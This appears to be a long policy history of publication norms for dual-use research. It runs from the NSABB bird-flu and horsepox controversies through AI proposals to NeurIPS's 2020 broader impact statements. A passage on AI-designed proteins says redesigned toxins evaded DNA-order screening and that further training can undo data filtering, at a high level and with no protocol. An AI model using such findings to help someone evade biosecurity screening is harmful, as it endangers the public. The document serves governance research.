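In February, the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, where they read the full and redacted papers under tight security. They concluded that redacting these papers would not work. The methods were not new, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. There was also no system for deciding who should receive the details, sending them to laboratories around the world and keeping them confidential. The group preferred full publication after the authorities had explained the research to the public and reviewed its safety, and wanted the pause to continue until then.

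The NSABB met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts. It heard from the authors and received a classified security briefing. All the voting members supported publishing Kawaoka's paper. They voted 12 to 6 to publish the data and methods in Fouchier's after some clarifications. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, and that the details could help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. They also worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding useful health information, which could damage cooperation on flu. The minority thought Fouchier's paper gave directly usable information and that its benefits would be slow to arrive.

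*Flu Review Criticized* (Richards) describes a letter to NIH in which one board member, Michael Osterholm, criticized the process. Tu reports an allegation from within the board that NIH, which manages the board, had chosen speakers who favored publication. HHS accepted the new advice on April 20. Earlier that month, the Dutch government had told Fouchier that he needed an export license before publishing, arguing that its export laws covered knowledge as well as goods. Fouchier said he would ignore the demand but later applied for a license and received it. Nature published Kawaoka's paper on May 2, and Science published Fouchier's in June.

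The board had delayed two papers by several months and prompted their authors to clarify them. No one knows whether it could have kept the details out of print, because it changed its advice before anyone had to refuse it. The two scientists had accepted the original advice, but they also had reason to stay on good terms with NIH, a major funder of their field.

Many scientists thought the NSABB had stepped in too late. Colleagues in other laboratories already knew much of the work, and Richard Ebright of Rutgers University, who opposed the research itself, called controls on publication "utterly futile." The board agreed that reviewers should identify such problems early in a project. A US policy issued that March required regular review of government-funded research on certain dangerous pathogens and toxins.

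Sharing details only with approved people raised another problem. A 1985 US directive said that the results of basic research should be either unrestricted or formally classified, and the NSABB's first proposal fit neither category. Tu also doubted that such a system would stop an insider. The FBI identified the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters as Bruce Ivins, whose decades of studying anthrax in US government laboratories would have given him a strong claim to see restricted research on it.

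### Horsepox, 2018

Biologists had the same argument again over a paper that PLOS ONE published in January 2018. In it, David Evans of the University of Alberta and two co-authors described how they had built the horsepox virus from manufactured DNA. Horsepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox, which the WHO declared eradicated in 1980. Tonix Pharmaceuticals had funded the work as a possible step toward a new smallpox vaccine, according to *Re-creation of Horsepox Virus* (Imperiale, 2018).

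Critics feared that the paper would help someone recreate smallpox. According to CIDRAP's *Step-by-step horsepox study stokes dual-use controversy*, Evans replied that it described nothing new to the field and that many scientists could do the work without a blueprint. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense specialist at George Mason University, thought the promised benefits were unnecessary and unlikely.

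*Horsepox and the need for a new norm* (Inglesby, 2018) made the strongest case for new rules. Tom Inglesby, who directed the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, pointed out that biosafety officers at Evans's university had approved the experiment. Their job was to prevent laboratory accidents, but the main danger came from the information in the paper. Evans sat on the WHO committee that oversees smallpox research, but the committee learned of the project only after it was finished. The CDC later said it would have shared its own horsepox strain, so earlier consultation might have made the synthesis unnecessary.

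Two journals had rejected the paper before PLOS ONE accepted it, according to ScienceAlert. WORLD's *Home grown smallpox* reported that, according to PLOS ONE, an internal committee had unanimously found that the benefits outweighed the risks. But the journal did not publish the committee's deliberations. Inglesby concluded that journals are a poor last line of defense, because a rejected author needs only one willing publisher. He wanted most of the scrutiny to come before a project is funded, and more openness at every stage.

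Openness has been a problem for government reviewers too. Congress's audit agency, GAO, recommended that HHS share key information about its risk reviews of pathogen research with scientists, Congress and the public. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendation, but said it would work toward greater transparency.

Later in 2018, PLOS Pathogens published four opposing opinions on the paper, which Coyne (2018) introduced in *Horsepox*. Even Esvelt (2018), one of the critics, accepted in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* that assembling the virus had been physically harmless and that the benefits might have justified publication. Thirteen years after the NSABB began work, scientists still disagreed about when to publish and who should decide.

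### The proposals for AI

Aviv Ovadya of the Thoughtful Technology Project and Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge published their first paper on the subject in July 2019, while OpenAI was releasing GPT-2 in stages. It was mainly about synthetic media, meaning images, sound, video or text that a program generates or alters. They did not recommend a rule for when to publish. Instead, they broke the decision into parts:

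- Content: researchers can release anything from a bare paper to a working system.
- Timing: they can publish at once, on a fixed date, after repeated reviews of the risk, or once something else has happened, such as another group's publication of the same technique.
- Distribution: they can release the work to everyone, to applicants they have approved, or to a trusted research community. People or organizations could also pass an audit that entitled them to all material at a given safety level.

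The last option adapts biosafety levels to clear people as well as classify research. Ovadya and Whittlestone also wanted experts who could assess a project when its researchers asked, and shared procedures for checking applicants. Researchers then checked applicants themselves, often by searching for their names online. Some laboratories were already withholding work voluntarily, so better procedures might lead them to release more.

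They also considered the attention that research attracts, since even an announcement can alert criminals to an opportunity they had missed. Keeping quiet has a drawback too. Publicity about voice cloning may give fraudsters ideas, but it may also persuade telephone companies to build defenses.

Ovadya and Whittlestone warned against assuming a technique was safe because nobody had yet misused it. Face2Face, a method for changing a person's expressions in a video, had existed for three years without becoming an easy-to-use product. Such a product could make misuse much easier and would be hard to withdraw. They called this one-way process an "access ratchet." They thought delay could be worthwhile if it gave others time to prepare.

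Whittlestone and Ovadya's second paper, *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (2019), started from a conflict within the Montréal Declaration, a set of principles for AI. One principle favored restricting publication when misuse was likely and would endanger public health or safety, while another held that AI research should remain open to all. Whittlestone and Ovadya thought that people disagreed less about the value of openness than about how serious the risks were, whether restriction would reduce them, and whether much more dangerous systems would arrive soon. Someone who thought GPT-2 was harmless could still support building procedures early if they expected its successors to be dangerous.

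They also argued that established institutions could make restriction more legitimate. If outsiders helped decide what to withhold, a company would find it harder to use safety as a pretext. Restricting release would still leave a few wealthy groups with more control over AI, but shared procedures might limit that.

Ovadya later contributed to the white paper that the Partnership on AI (PAI) published in May 2021. Besides its six recommendations, the paper listed two ideas from biology as subjects for further work. One was an advisory body for AI modeled on the NSABB. Partnership on AI encouraged the field to explore the idea, and noted that it would be better not to wait for an event comparable to the anthrax attacks. The other was a set of risk levels for AI research, similar to biosafety levels. It suggested six factors that might place research at a higher level:

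- The technique makes some activity vastly easier to carry out on a large scale.
- The research affects vulnerable communities or involves legally protected characteristics.
- It represents a significant advance in a contentious area.
- It departs radically from common machine-learning designs.
- It makes it possible to impersonate people or imitate human abilities.
- Its applications could violate human rights or civil liberties, or weaken institutions.

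A higher level would mean more scrutiny, not a presumption against publishing. PAI hoped that shared categories would help funders choose projects, publishers decide which papers needed extra review, and researchers understand what was expected of them. It cited stem-cell research, where journals had based their ethical guidelines on the work of an international scientific society.

PAI listed factors but did not say how to combine them or how many levels there should be. GPT-2 would probably have met at least two of the factors, since it imitated human writing and made such text cheap to produce in bulk. But much AI research imitates some human ability, so that factor alone would not separate the most dangerous papers from the rest.

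### How well the comparison holds

In biology, dangerous knowledge and dangerous material are usually separate. Someone who reads a paper on bird flu still needs a virus, a suitable laboratory and practical skill, and governments can restrict access to the virus and the laboratory. Smallpox, for example, has only two official repositories, one in the United States and one in Russia. In AI, an author may publish the tool itself, which anyone can copy at almost no cost. The contrast is not absolute. The synthesis of horsepox showed that written instructions and purchased DNA can replace a stored virus, and a description of a large AI model is of limited use to someone who cannot afford the computing power to train it.

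Publication norms in AI would also need cooperation from far more people than the bird flu pause, which began with a few dozen researchers in a specialized field. NeurIPS alone receives thousands of submissions a year, and two master's students had copied GPT-2. Ovadya and Whittlestone warned about the "defector problem," in which a group that ignores an agreement gains an advantage over those that keep it. An agreement among the few companies able to train the largest models would be more realistic than one covering every machine-learning researcher, but it would also strengthen those companies' control over access.

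NIH could influence the bird flu researchers because it funded their kind of work. Companies fund much of AI research, so a government board would have no grant to withhold from them. The horsepox project shows that biology has this problem too. Governments can use the law instead, as the Dutch government did with Fouchier, but export rules vary by country, and the Dutch demand applied to only one of the two papers.

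Biologists can start with a list of dangerous organisms. The 2012 US policy covered fifteen high-risk pathogens and toxins, according to Tu. AI has no obvious equivalent, because a general method may have thousands of uses. Ovadya and Whittlestone noted that convincing computer dialogue, a longstanding goal of language research, could be used to support people or to manipulate them. Two papers that looked harmless separately might be dangerous together, or a field might advance in steps so small that no single paper seemed dangerous.

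Even in biology, lists have proved too narrow. On July 28, 2026, the White House released a policy that restricts dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new or stronger abilities, and certain international research. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) reports that the policy replaced rules built around a limited list of pathogens with an approach based on the work's possible consequences. The policy follows from a presidential order on biological research safety (NIH, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). PAI's six factors also concern consequences, but biologists can define the harm they fear, a severe epidemic, much more precisely than PAI could define damage to institutions.

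The case for publishing also depends on what defenders can do with the information. The NSABB's majority expected the bird flu papers to help with surveillance and vaccine planning. A smallpox vaccine already exists, though Inglesby warned that supplies were limited and that almost nobody was immune. Synthetic media has no equivalent of a vaccine, but Ovadya and Whittlestone suggested partial defenses, such as watermarks and requiring consent from anyone whose voice a program copies. Under Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, publishing does little for defenders who lack a workable remedy.

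These differences make it hard to copy biology's rules. AI researchers can still follow biology's example by assessing projects before they are finished and setting up a secure way to share sensitive details before anyone needs one.

### PAI's doubts and the limits of review boards

PAI had its own reservations about the NSABB model. The NSABB is an American body and AI research is global, so other countries would need equivalents. PAI also thought the bird flu reversal left the board's effectiveness unclear. PAI had studied that episode in *What the AI Community Can Learn From Sneezing Ferrets* (2020), five months before suggesting that AI might need a similar body.

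It was more doubtful about review boards, which look at risks to participants and miss much privately funded work. Rules may also exempt studies that reuse existing data, as much machine learning does, and quality assurance work, a description that could fit a good deal of corporate research. Countries run their boards differently, and extending the system to AI would take new regulation and a lot of money.

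A board could in principle consider the effects on society as well, but it would need people who could judge, for example, both a face-recognition method and how police might use it. It would also have to decide which distant effects count, whereas an ordinary review board can focus on an identifiable group of participants. PAI therefore suggested that laboratories start with something more flexible, such as discussing possible consequences when they plan a project.

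### What the AI field adopted

No major AI conference appears to have created an equivalent of the NSABB or sorted submissions into PAI's proposed risk levels. NeurIPS came closer to a review board's case-by-case method, with a separate ethics review for papers that reviewers flag. This review happens when a paper is ready to publish, which critics of the NSABB thought was too late.

Individual laboratories had already tried several of the options on Ovadya and Whittlestone's list. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, and the Grover team vetted applicants for its largest model. Companies selling synthetic media also set limits. Synthesia, which makes synthetic video, accepted only closely vetted clients. Lyrebird made users read particular phrases aloud before it would clone a voice, so that they could not upload a recording of someone else. But each organization made its own rules, a practice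 Ovadya and Whittlestone had hoped shared institutions would replace.

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels, loosely based on biosafety levels. Anthropic uses them to match safeguards to the abilities of its own models, not to classify research papers.

### AI-designed proteins and controlled access

Biosecurity-style publication rules have been most clearly useful in AI research that is itself about biology. In October 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing for a workshop on AI safety at the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design. With his Microsoft colleague Bruce Wittmann and the biochemist David Baker, he tested whether AI could redesign a known toxin so that DNA suppliers, which screen orders for dangerous sequences, would fail to recognize it. Virtually all the potentially harmful sequences passed the screening,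 according to The Tech (2025). The researchers ran the tests on computers to find weaknesses in the screening.

At the workshop, Greg McKelvey, who was responsible for biosecurity at the US National Security Council, advised the researchers not to distribute their paper. They instead worked in confidence with DNA suppliers, biosecurity organizations and policymakers for ten months. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* compares this to the handling of a previously unknown software flaw. The researchers first told the people who could fix the problem, and told the public only after suppliers had widely adopted improved screening. Live Science's *AI can now be used to design brand-new viruses* reports that an average of 3 percent of the potentially dangerous sequences still passed the improved tools.

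*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* appeared in *Science* on October 2, 2025. Publishing everything would have let other scientists check the results but might also have helped someone evade the new screening. The people consulted disagreed about how much to release, and Horvitz recalled tension among the peer reviewers over the same question.

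They decided to publish the paper but control access to the sensitive data and code. Researchers apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, and state who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. The material is in several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software, and successful applicants sign agreements with confidentiality terms. IBBIS can release material more widely if the danger falls, and another trusted organization can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft provided an endowment to fund the program indefinitely. Microsoft believes Science was the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access for an information hazard.

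This is close to the mechanism the NSABB had called for in 2012 and the WHO group had thought impossible to create quickly. It answers most of the practical questions raised at the Geneva meeting, including who decides, on what grounds, and how the material reaches approved users. It does not remove the danger from an insider with good credentials, and it depends on every recipient keeping the material confidential.

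The circumstances were also unusually favorable. Delay gave DNA suppliers, an identifiable group, time to improve their screening. The researchers wanted to restrict their sensitive findings, and their employer could pay for the system. Microsoft hopes that other fields will copy the arrangement, but that would be harder for a laboratory with less money or with a discovery that no particular group can defend against.

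Controlled access is less useful once a developer has published a model's weights. Many AI models for biology are small and openly available, and users can often remove safeguards that the developer added after training. One alternative is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026, *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported tests of this method on protein models. Filtering was effective and selective, but users could sometimes undo its effects with further training. That matters because some developers have cited such filtering as a reason they can safely publish their weights.

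If further training can restore what a developer left out, the value of leaving it out depends largely on who can obtain the missing data. The tiers at IBBIS control access to the material from one study. A broader system would have to classify biological datasets from many laboratories, including data that researchers now share freely. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), treats the governance of biological data as a separate part of preventing biological attacks, alongside controls on AI tools and the screening of DNA orders.

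## 2020: NeurIPS requires a statement of broader impact

In February 2020, NeurIPS announced that anyone submitting a paper that year would have to discuss how the work might affect society. An advisory board for AI or a set of risk levels would have needed institutions that the field did not have, but NeurIPS could add this requirement to a review process that thousands of authors already went through every year. Hecht and his co-authors had proposed much the same requirement two years earlier, but with different penalties.

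### What authors and reviewers had to do

NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) required authors to describe the "potential broader impact" of their work, including its ethical aspects and future consequences for society, good and bad. Its only stated reason was the need for "a balanced perspective." The general chair, Hugo Larochelle, and the four program chairs, Hsuan-Tien Lin, Maria-Florina Balcan, Raia Hadsell and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, signed the call.

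In its template for papers, NeurIPS (2020) suggested four things to discuss:

- who might benefit from the research
- whom it might put at a disadvantage
- what would happen if the system failed
- whether the method took advantage of biases in the data

The statement went at the end of the paper under its own heading and did not count toward the eight-page limit.

In its FAQ for authors, NeurIPS (2020) let researchers write that the broader impact discussion did not apply if their work was very theoretical, or so general that they foresaw no particular application. It supplied a sentence they could use to say so. For everyone else it offered a stock paragraph with gaps to fill in, of the kind Hecht and his co-authors had expected some researchers to paste in. The paragraph had places for a positive impact, a negative consequence and the reason for it, and a caution about what might happen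 if the system failed.

NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) asked reviewers whether the authors had adequately addressed the broader impact of their work, including possible harms. Reviewers could answer yes, no or only partially. The guidelines repeated the wording of the call but did not explain what would count as adequate.

The organizers' first public comments contradicted these instructions. Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, told VentureBeat (2020) that the statements would appear only in the final versions of papers. Reviewers were not supposed to know who had written a paper, and Littman said this would keep them from finding out. But reviewers had the statements by the time reviewing began in July. The program chairs rejected no paper for lacking a statement, but they required every accepted paper to include one before publication.

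### Two provisions that readers confused

NeurIPS assured authors in the FAQ that it would not reject a paper solely because of its broader impact section. But it warned in the call for papers that it might reject a paper on ethical grounds, however good the science was. Its examples were methods, applications or data that create or reinforce unfair bias, or whose main purpose is harm or injury.

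The first provision applied to the impact statement, and the second to the research itself. If a team submitted a useful new algorithm with a single careless line about its effects, reviewers could mark the statement as inadequate, but NeurIPS would not reject the paper for that alone. NeurIPS could, however, reject a paper on a system designed mainly to injure people, even if its statement was frank and thorough.

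The two judgments also followed different procedures. Reviewers flagged ethical concerns in a separate question and were told to keep them out of their numerical score. If the area chair, the more senior volunteer handling the paper, shared the concern, reviewers with expertise in both ethics and machine learning would examine it. Ashurst, Campbell and colleagues (2020) accordingly counted the statement and the ethical criterion as two new mechanisms in *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research*, which describes a workshop at that year's conference.

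The 2020 NeurIPS call for papers allowed the conference to reject papers solely on ethical grounds, and the program chairs reported rejecting four for ethical reasons. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) incorrectly states that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on those grounds that year.

The provisions could also together discourage honesty. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University who did not publish at NeurIPS, described the problem in *The NeurIPS 2020 broader impacts experiment* (2020). If an author describes a danger that reviewers would never have noticed, a reviewer may flag the paper, and the ethics reviewers may then recommend rejection. NeurIPS could still truthfully say that it had not rejected the paper for its statement. Hullman concluded that the author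 would be slightly safer keeping quiet.

Hecht's advice would have reduced this risk. He told reviewers to judge how rigorously authors disclosed the impacts of their work, not the impacts themselves. But the question directly after the one about the statement was about ethical concerns, and it asked reviewers to judge the impacts. NeurIPS accepted some flagged papers on condition that the authors discuss the risks more clearly, so a candid statement could sometimes help. Authors had no way of knowing this when they submitted.

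### Funding and financial conflicts

NeurIPS introduced a second disclosure at the same time. NeurIPS's *Funding Transparency Statement* told authors of accepted papers to report two kinds of financial ties from the 36 months before submission:

- Support for the work itself from third parties, such as government grants, company scholarships, donated computer hardware and cloud computing.
- Other financial relationships that people might think had influenced the paper. Examples included part-time jobs, sabbaticals at companies, lecture fees and seats on a startup's advisory board. Authors had to report these regardless of the amount.

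The rule revealed the most about university researchers, because a professor's affiliation does not show a part-time job at a technology company or a gift of expensive processors. Full-time company employees normally have their employer named under the paper's title.

Authors added the disclosure only after acceptance, so reviewers never saw it. This kept reviewers from identifying a paper's authors, but it also meant that they could not consider the authors' financial interests when judging the broader impact statement. Only readers of the published paper could compare the disclosure with the impact statement. An undated version of the *Funding Transparency Statement* does not mention 2020, which suggests that NeurIPS kept the requirement in later years.

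Roger Grosse, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, suggested that the conference ask its corporate sponsors to publish statements about their own broader impact. Neither the call for papers nor the funding rule included this.

### From the Hecht proposal to a conference rule

In 2018, the year of the Hecht proposal, NeurIPS held a workshop on ethical, social and governance issues in AI, and it held similar ones in later years. At a town hall in 2019, organizers raised the possibility of requiring authors to report their models' carbon footprints. The 2020 call did not include this requirement, and Littman explained that many papers used too little computing for it to matter.

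The organizers explained the broader impact statement more fully in a blog post, which Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) quote in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*. They wrote that researchers were obliged to consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as benefits, because the field's effect on society was growing. Deborah Raji of the AI Now Institute at New York University suggested that the rule might also be a response to questionable papers at recent conferences. One described a program that generated social media comments and could have spread misinformation.

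None of these accounts credits Hecht's group with the idea. The FAQ links to the group's white paper and blog post as motivation and guidance for authors. The group probably influenced the rule, given the resemblance that Nanayakkara and colleagues noted. The public record does not show who suggested the rule to the program chairs, what alternatives they considered, or whether the NeurIPS Board had to approve it.

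Hecht later published suggestions for authors and joined a December 2020 panel on ethical oversight in peer review; NeurIPS's *Ethical oversight in the peer review process* (2020) lists him among the speakers. But he was evidently not speaking for the conference when he advised reviewers, since he presented his view as the proposal's and added that NeurIPS's leaders should probably address the question directly.

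NeurIPS also departed from the proposal in three ways. Hecht's group wanted reviewers to reject finished papers for poor disclosure, but not for the harm they might do. NeurIPS allowed rejection for potential harm but not for poor disclosure, and it dropped the proposal's requirement that authors support their claims with references.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of NeurIPS's main counterparts, later introduced a requirement with almost the same wording, as Jessica Hullman (2024) noted in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*.

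### Guidance from outside the conference

Apart from the template and the model sentences, NeurIPS left most of the explaining to others. Its FAQ pointed to one published example, in a paper by Gillick and colleagues, and to a blog post from the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford. Ashurst, Anderljung and five colleagues wrote the post, *A Guide to Writing the NeurIPS Impact Statement*. The five included Shevlane and Dafoe, who had written about the offense-defense balance of publication. The seven called their guide unofficial. They hoped that practice in assessing impacts would gradually give machine-learning researchers more expertise in governing technology, and closer ties to policymakers and to researchers in other fields.

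Hecht's suggestions were the other main source of advice. He recommended a "big tent" approach, in which reviewers would accept many kinds of statement while the community worked out its standards.

Neither source establishes what the conference wanted the statements for. Prunkl and colleagues listed several possible aims, including raising awareness, predicting effects, detecting unethical research and getting researchers to take responsibility. These aims call for different statements, because researchers have more reason to be guarded when reviewers use the statements to detect unethical work than when the only aim is reflection. Hullman attended related workshops to find out the purpose, and heard the organizers and their supporters call the requirement an experiment. She accepted that as honest, but thought it gave researchers little reason to trust the experiment's direction. Littman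 answered, in effect, that nobody could write the standards in advance, and he expected them to develop over several conferences.

### How researchers reacted

Much of the early argument took place on Twitter. Maria Skoularidou, a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge, thought writing a statement might make some authors reconsider whether their work was worth submitting. Grosse asked for an example of a paper that someone should withhold for that reason.

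Joseph Redmon created YOLO, a popular program that finds and labels objects in images fast enough to follow them in video. In a tweet quoted in The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits*, he offered himself as an example of a researcher who had stopped working on computer vision because he saw the effect his work was having. He had enjoyed the work, but its military uses and threat to privacy "became impossible to ignore." The NeurIPS rule prompted him to speak about a decision he had already made.

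Some people thought Redmon should have responded differently. Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020) reported that Kevin Zakka, a master's student at Stanford, argued that Redmon could have used his reputation to warn the field, and that others suggested he work only on medical images. Redmon eventually returned to AI research. His website says that he left after YOLOv3, the third version of the program, and now works at the research institute Ai2. He helps build AI models for environmental and humanitarian groups there, and had a paper at a leading computer-vision conference in 2026.

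**Can researchers foresee the effects?** Grosse argued that predicting the social effects of AI takes expertise, and that specialists and dedicated organizations should do it instead of each paper's authors. Redmon thought it was a bad argument that researchers could ignore a question because it was hard and somebody else could answer it. Raji called this attitude a misunderstanding of a researcher's responsibility. She said industry adopts new methods so quickly that their authors need to consider the consequences early, but she acknowledged that her education had given her little vocabulary for doing so.

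These replies make a stronger case that researchers should think about consequences than that they can predict them. In *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020), Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford cited the NeurIPS rule as part of a wider movement and cautioned that projecting harms was "by no means trivial." Prunkl and colleagues agreed that projecting harms was especially difficult for foundational research, because one technique may have many applications, and even social scientists find their effects hard to predict. In their view, AI researchers are well placed to identify possible applications and technical weaknesses, and can get help from other disciplines with the social consequences.

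NeurIPS answered this objection by exempting theoretical work, so mathematicians did not have to invent uses for their theorems. But the exemption also covered work that was general without being theoretical, and a general method may affect more people than one built for a single task.

Grosse also predicted that the policy would make important issues seem trivial. Supporters thought even a poor statement was worth having. Jack Poulson, founder of the watchdog group Tech Inquiry, saw "a lot of value even in getting people to think about these things," according to a news report that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted. Which side was right depends on whether writing a weak statement leads a researcher to think harder the next time or to consider the matter closed, and in February 2020 nobody had evidence either way.

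One commenter on Ofer's LessWrong post *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement* (2020) complained that the rule was "wokeness gone wild." The same commenter had objected to the conference's earlier change of name from NIPS to NeurIPS. Another thought that the worst outcome would be some extra padding in papers. These few comments cannot show how many machine-learning researchers feared that politics would influence reviews, but the fear had some basis. Redmon said that hardly any research on facial recognition would be published if the field took broader impacts seriously. Researchers in that area might reasonably have wondered whether reviewers with similar views would use the rule against them.

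NeurIPS gave authors some protection by promising not to reject a paper for its statement alone and by using specialist reviewers for ethical concerns. Prunkl and colleagues thought more was necessary. They warned that the community might split along political or institutional lines, and that authors would resist if they believed reviewers' politics were affecting decisions. They wanted the conference to publish its procedures and the standards by which reviewers judged statements.

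### The comparison with review boards and funders

Prunkl and colleagues published the most systematic early assessment of the requirement in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2021. Five of the six authors had already tried to make the requirement succeed by working on the Centre for the Governance of AI's guide, but the group was far from sure that it would.

They compared it with three older arrangements. Some computing conferences run by the ACM, the professional society to which Hecht's group belonged, already checked whether studies of users had treated them ethically. The differences were these:

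| Arrangement | Research covered | Effects considered | Good or bad effects | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS statement | Nearly all, except very theoretical work | Later effects on society | Both | After the research |
| Institutional review board | Studies of people | Effects of the study itself | Both | Before the research |
| Some ACM conferences | Varies by conference | Effects of the study itself | Both | After the research |
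| Research funders | All | Later effects on society | Mostly good | Before the research |

The NeurIPS requirement covered the broadest subject but came late in the research process. An author writing a statement a week before the deadline could describe a problem but could hardly redesign the project. The rule could still influence the author's next project, and Prunkl and colleagues hoped it would eventually produce a generation of researchers who chose their subjects with society in mind.

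A British experiment suggested that asking earlier would not be enough. A government funding council required nanoscience grant applicants to list environmental, health, social and ethical risks. Most listed minor matters such as laboratory safety, very few discussed environmental effects, and none discussed future effects on society. In interviews, applicants said they had felt "out of their depth" and did not know what methods to use. Those who dealt with larger effects had brought in specialists from other disciplines. This is some of the best evidence for Grosse's view that the task needs expertise, but it also shows that researchers can do better with help.

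In 2015, the computer networking conference ACM SIGCOMM had to judge the ethics of a paper before its members had agreed on standards. The paper studied internet censorship by using the browsers of thousands of people around the world, without their knowledge or consent, to test which websites were accessible. After a long debate, the program committee published it with a statement at the top about the ethical controversy. In 2020, NeurIPS was asking its reviewers to consider a much wider range of effects, on which the field had even less agreement.

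### Benefits, risks and proposed repairs

Prunkl and colleagues expected four benefits from the requirement. Researchers might notice opportunities and dangers earlier, giving governments more time to respond. They or others might then act, for example by developing a safeguard or changing a project's direction. Authors would become more aware of the people their work might affect. A large collection of statements could also show where the field agreed about a risk, which would help policymakers, and where it needed more discussion.

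Prunkl and colleagues also worried that the statements could create a false sense of security. A statement that exaggerates benefits or leaves out a serious risk may reassure readers more than having no statement would. Trivial statements could have a similar effect on the whole field if people began to treat a paragraph by a computer scientist as a substitute for careful social research. Prunkl and colleagues compared this to asking ethicists whether a computer could feasibly carry out some definition of fairness. They noted that NeurIPS had consulted outside experts about papers with ethical concerns, and wanted such experts to help assess the statements too. They also suggested training sessions and a pool of experts whom authors could consult.

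A separate section at the end of a paper may make ethics look like an afterthought. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, had dropped its separate "Pathways to Impact" section because it wanted applicants to consider impact throughout their proposals. NeurIPS could not easily copy this, since it receives only finished papers.

Another concern was that company researchers might feel pressure to mention only minor risks, since a frank statement could hurt sales or create legal liability. University researchers have reasons to promote their work too, but companies' share of papers was growing. Prunkl and colleagues recommended looking for ways to reduce the legal and reputational risks of honesty, and collecting data on whether authors' institutions seemed to influence what they wrote. The new funding disclosures could have helped with the data collection.

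Prunkl and colleagues also recommended ways to get authors to put more effort into their statements. A good statement takes time that authors would rather spend on the paper, particularly if the statement has little effect on acceptance. They proposed prizes for the best statements and encouraged authors to cite good ones, since researchers care about citations. They also wanted clearer guidance, with examples, but warned that very detailed instructions would produce stock answers.

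They also favored making the statements part of peer review, and possibly rejecting papers with unsatisfactory ones. This would give authors a reason to take the task seriously. It would also make the problem Hullman had identified more serious, unless reviewers could reward an author for admitting a risk without holding the risk against the paper. Studies of institutional review boards give reason to doubt that they could, because boards often reach different decisions about similar research, even though they consider a much narrower set of harms.

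## What authors wrote in the statements, and what they thought of them

NeurIPS required a broader impact statement in each of the 1,898 papers in its 2020 proceedings. One group of researchers measured all the statements, a second read 300 of them closely, and a third surveyed researchers about writing them. A typical statement was one short paragraph that gave more space to benefits than to harms, and most of the authors surveyed had spent less than two hours on theirs.

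### Length and opt-outs

For *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues extracted the statement from every paper and combined it with the paper's subject area and its authors' employers and locations. Carolyn Ashurst had also helped write the unofficial guide for authors.

The statements had a mean length of 169 words, or about seven sentences, and a median of 138. The shortest read "Not applicable." The longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, ran to 4,337 words and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that analysis.

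To count the authors who had opted out by saying that the section did not apply, Ashurst and colleagues treated any statement of more than 60 words as a real attempt and read the 361 shorter ones. They classified 185 as opt-outs, about 10 percent of all statements. They found 74 statements ambiguous, including one whose authors wrote only that their method "brings risk", and counted 45 of these as opt-outs. The share would have been 7 percent if they had counted none of the 74, and 11 percent if they had counted all of them.

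Statements varied most by subject area. A quarter of theory papers and 24 percent of optimization papers opted out, compared with 2 percent of papers on applications and 1 percent of those on the social aspects of machine learning. Three-quarters of theory papers did not opt out, although NeurIPS had told their authors they could. Statements averaged 117 words in theory papers and 203 in applied papers. They averaged only 166 words in computer vision, the field Joseph Redmon had left because of its effects, and 223 in papers on language, even with the GPT-3 paper excluded.

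Differences by employer were small. The opt-out rate was 11 percent for papers with only academic authors, 9 percent for mixed teams and 7 percent for papers written entirely by company staff, though that last figure is based on eight papers. Statements averaged 182 words when all of a paper's authors worked in the United States and 135 when they all worked in China. Writing in a second language may explain part of that gap.

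So company researchers did not refuse the task more often than academics. But Prunkl and colleagues had worried that company authors would mention only minor risks, which a word count cannot detect. The dataset also leaves out rejected papers. The program chairs reported that about 9 percent of all submissions had no impact section and that most sections were about 100 words long. Either authors expanded their statements after acceptance or the rejected papers had shorter ones.

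### Benefits and harms

NeurIPS had asked authors to discuss both good and bad outcomes. To see how authors balanced the two, Ashurst and colleagues counted words related to "positive" and "negative," leaving out any that were negated. The average statement had 4.6 positive words and 3.6 negative ones. Words related to "strength" outnumbered those related to "limitation" by more than two to one. About 80 percent of statements had at least one negative word, so most authors who favored the benefits did not ignore harm altogether.

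The researchers called this a crude measure. If an author wrote that a method could be used in healthcare, for example, the count would miss the implied benefit. They suggested that some authors had confused the NeurIPS statement with the statements funders ask for, which focus on benefits. Prunkl and colleagues had also warned that cognitive biases, such as looking for evidence that confirms what one already believes, could affect both authors and reviewers.

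A close reading of the statements supports the word counts. Nanayakkara and colleagues put the papers in random order and analyzed 300 statements, stopping when new ones added little. Some authors described only benefits. Others described mostly benefits and added a brief caveat near the end, such as that any method of this type might have military uses. Some did not mention society and explained only what their work contributed to the field.

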